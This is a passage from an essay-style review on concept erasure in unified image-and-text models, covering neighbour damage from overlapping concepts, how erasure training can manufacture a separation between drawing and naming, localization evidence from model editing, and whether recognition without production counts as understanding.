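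The same study found that knowledge can pass between the tasks when they need the same information. Training the model to draw and edit geometric diagrams, as well as to answer questions, raised its score on Geometry3K, a test of geometry problems, from 59.9 to 65.4. Using the same diagrams for description exercises instead raised it to only 63.6. This makes it less plausible in general that models store knowledge for each task completely separately, but it does not show how a model stores a particular concept such as churches.

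### Overlapping concepts and damage to neighbours

A degraded store should also affect concepts similar to the erased one. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, proposed a mathematical version of this idea in September 2026. They treat a concept as a region of an image generator's internal activity. The overlap κ is the share of the erased concept's region that also belongs to other concepts. Under their assumptions,

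$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here ε is the highest probability, for any prompt, that the edited model still draws the concept. γ is the upper limit on the average change in activity for other concepts, and L is the fastest rate at which the probability of drawing something can change as the activity changes. If L stays the same and the erasure is equally thorough, doubling the overlap doubles this lower limit on the disturbance, though the actual disturbance may be well above the limit.

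None of the 13 erasure methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 combined more than 90% erasure success with more than 80% preservation of related concepts, averaged over five targets. STEREO, one of the strongest methods, preserved 32% of the model's original ability to draw concepts related to castles, such as fortresses, and 2% for concepts related to dogs. The estimated overlap was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs.

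The link with overlap is less certain than those two cases suggest. Four of the five targets were animals. Across five more targets and four methods, average preservation fell only from 65% to 59% as overlap increased. The overlap estimate for castles was also higher at an earlier drawing step (0.77) and in another model, SDXL (0.72), so we can't assume that buildings overlap little. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports that erasing Van Gogh's style left five other artists' styles largely intact, but the overlap experiments covered only objects.

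The theorem may not apply to a late block, because it assumes that erasure changes the activity at the layer where the researchers measured overlap, and a late block can leave that activity unchanged. In the small network, features A and B shared an axis completely. Suppressing B at the output left the error for A unchanged at 0.0203, while removing their shared direction raised it to 0.0457. When erasing a concept spares its neighbours, the reason may therefore be a late block rather than little overlap between the concepts.

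Wang and colleagues measured only drawing, but their account suggests a test for unified models. If recognition uses the same overlapping regions, thoroughly erasing churches should make chapels harder to name as well as to draw. If chapels become hard to draw but remain easy to name, even in difficult photographs, the two tasks probably depend on at least partly different things or need very different amounts of detail.

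### Erasure searches for a separation

Plaut's simulations showed that even random damage can produce a dissociation in a network without separate parts. Trained erasure raises a further problem because it is optimized to remove one ability while disturbing others as little as possible, whereas the damage from a stroke is not selected to ruin speech and spare comprehension. Successful erasure shows that training can separate the abilities, but not that they were separate in the intact model.

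A simple calculation shows how easy such a search can be. The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Let the gradients for drawing and naming churches be g_draw and g_name. A small change v lowers drawing and leaves naming alone, to a first approximation, if

$$v\cdot g_{\text{draw}}<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot g_{\text{name}}=0$$

A small change to the weights can lower drawing without affecting naming unless the two tasks' gradients lie on the same line, which is very unlikely in a model with billions of weights. If the cosine between the gradients is c, the best change that spares naming lowers drawing √(1 − c²) times as fast as the best unrestricted change. Even at c = 0.95, when the two tasks respond almost identically to changes in the weights, that is 31% as fast. The calculation covers only small changes, and taking drawing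 from 96% to 5% is a large one, but it suggests that training can usually start to separate the tasks.

Experiments on language models support this worry. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-weight model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They chose the heads whose activity best predicted truthfulness, and the best edit they could find worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. But edits trained at 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the first result doesn't show that the chosen heads store truthfulness. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough on their own.

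Facts in language models can similarly be changed at many layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that one method of replacing facts in GPT-J succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last. So if editing five layers of Janus-Pro stops it from drawing churches, that is little evidence that those layers store the ability to draw them.

The objection is strongest when the erasure training rewards the model for answering questions about photographs. EAR and Obliviate don't use this reward, so their training does not directly select for weights that preserve recognition. Indirect selection could still occur, because both methods are meant to leave most of the model's output unchanged, and a researcher might choose settings after seeing which edited model answers best.

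A control could show how much of the separation comes from the search itself. The researcher would apply the same training to an arbitrary division within drawing, such as stopping the model from drawing churches in snow while rewarding it for drawing them in sunshine. Success would be poor evidence that the original model stored snowy and sunny churches separately. If this separation takes as little training and does as little harm as the one between drawing and naming, then separating drawing from naming reveals almost nothing about the original model. If drawing and naming are much easier to separate, it is more plausible that they were already separate. Evidence from before any edit, such as finding that the two tasks require different units, would be stronger.

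### Whether the surviving ability is understanding

So far, "understanding" has meant success on tests with text answers. Whether passing those tests shows understanding depends partly on what it means to grasp a concept.

On one view, understanding a concept only requires recognising examples and drawing correct conclusions from them. Someone who understands churches can pick one out among town halls and would expect to find an altar inside. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but could not draw it well enough for a stranger to recognise it, and it would be odd to say they do not know the face. By this standard, an edited model that passes demanding tests of recognition and inference still understands churches.

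The opposing view is that grasping a concept includes being able to produce instances of it. Wen and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" as a principle behind their benchmark. A defender of this view can reply that the person in the face example may remember the face in detail but lack the skill to draw it. With a police artist drawing for them, they could ask for a narrower nose or heavier eyebrows until the picture looked right.

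A lack of general skill can't explain an edited model's failure, since the model drew churches before the edit and still draws castles. Because the failure is specific to churches, it is more natural to suspect that the model has lost some of its knowledge about them. This seems the best argument for the production view, but it works only if the edit removed knowledge. If the edit broke a link instead, the model may still draw a church from a description, and it would then pass the production test as well.

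A person correcting a police artist's sketch also relies on recognition, since they only have to notice what looks wrong. The edited model could judge another model's pictures of a church in the same way, and this should count as producing a church if correcting the sketch counts as producing the face.

Anyone who holds the production view also has to explain why pictures matter more than words. Pictures and written descriptions are both representations, so an edited model that can describe a church well enough for someone else to draw it has produced a representation of a church. If understanding required producing a picture, a model with no image output could not understand churches at all, however well it reasoned about them.

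Recognition alone is too weak a requirement, however. A classifier could sort churches from other buildings by their outlines without connecting churches to anything else. Correct statements in text are not enough either, because a model can learn them without being able to apply them to a photograph. The recognition view is most convincing when it requires both, so that the model must identify an unfamiliar building as a church and describe what might happen there on a Sunday.

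The two views disagree most clearly if the model had separate stores for recognizing and drawing the concept, and the edit destroyed only the one for drawing. Defenders of the recognition view would say the model has lost a skill but kept the concept, while defenders of the production view would say it has lost part of the concept. More measurements would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept every score.
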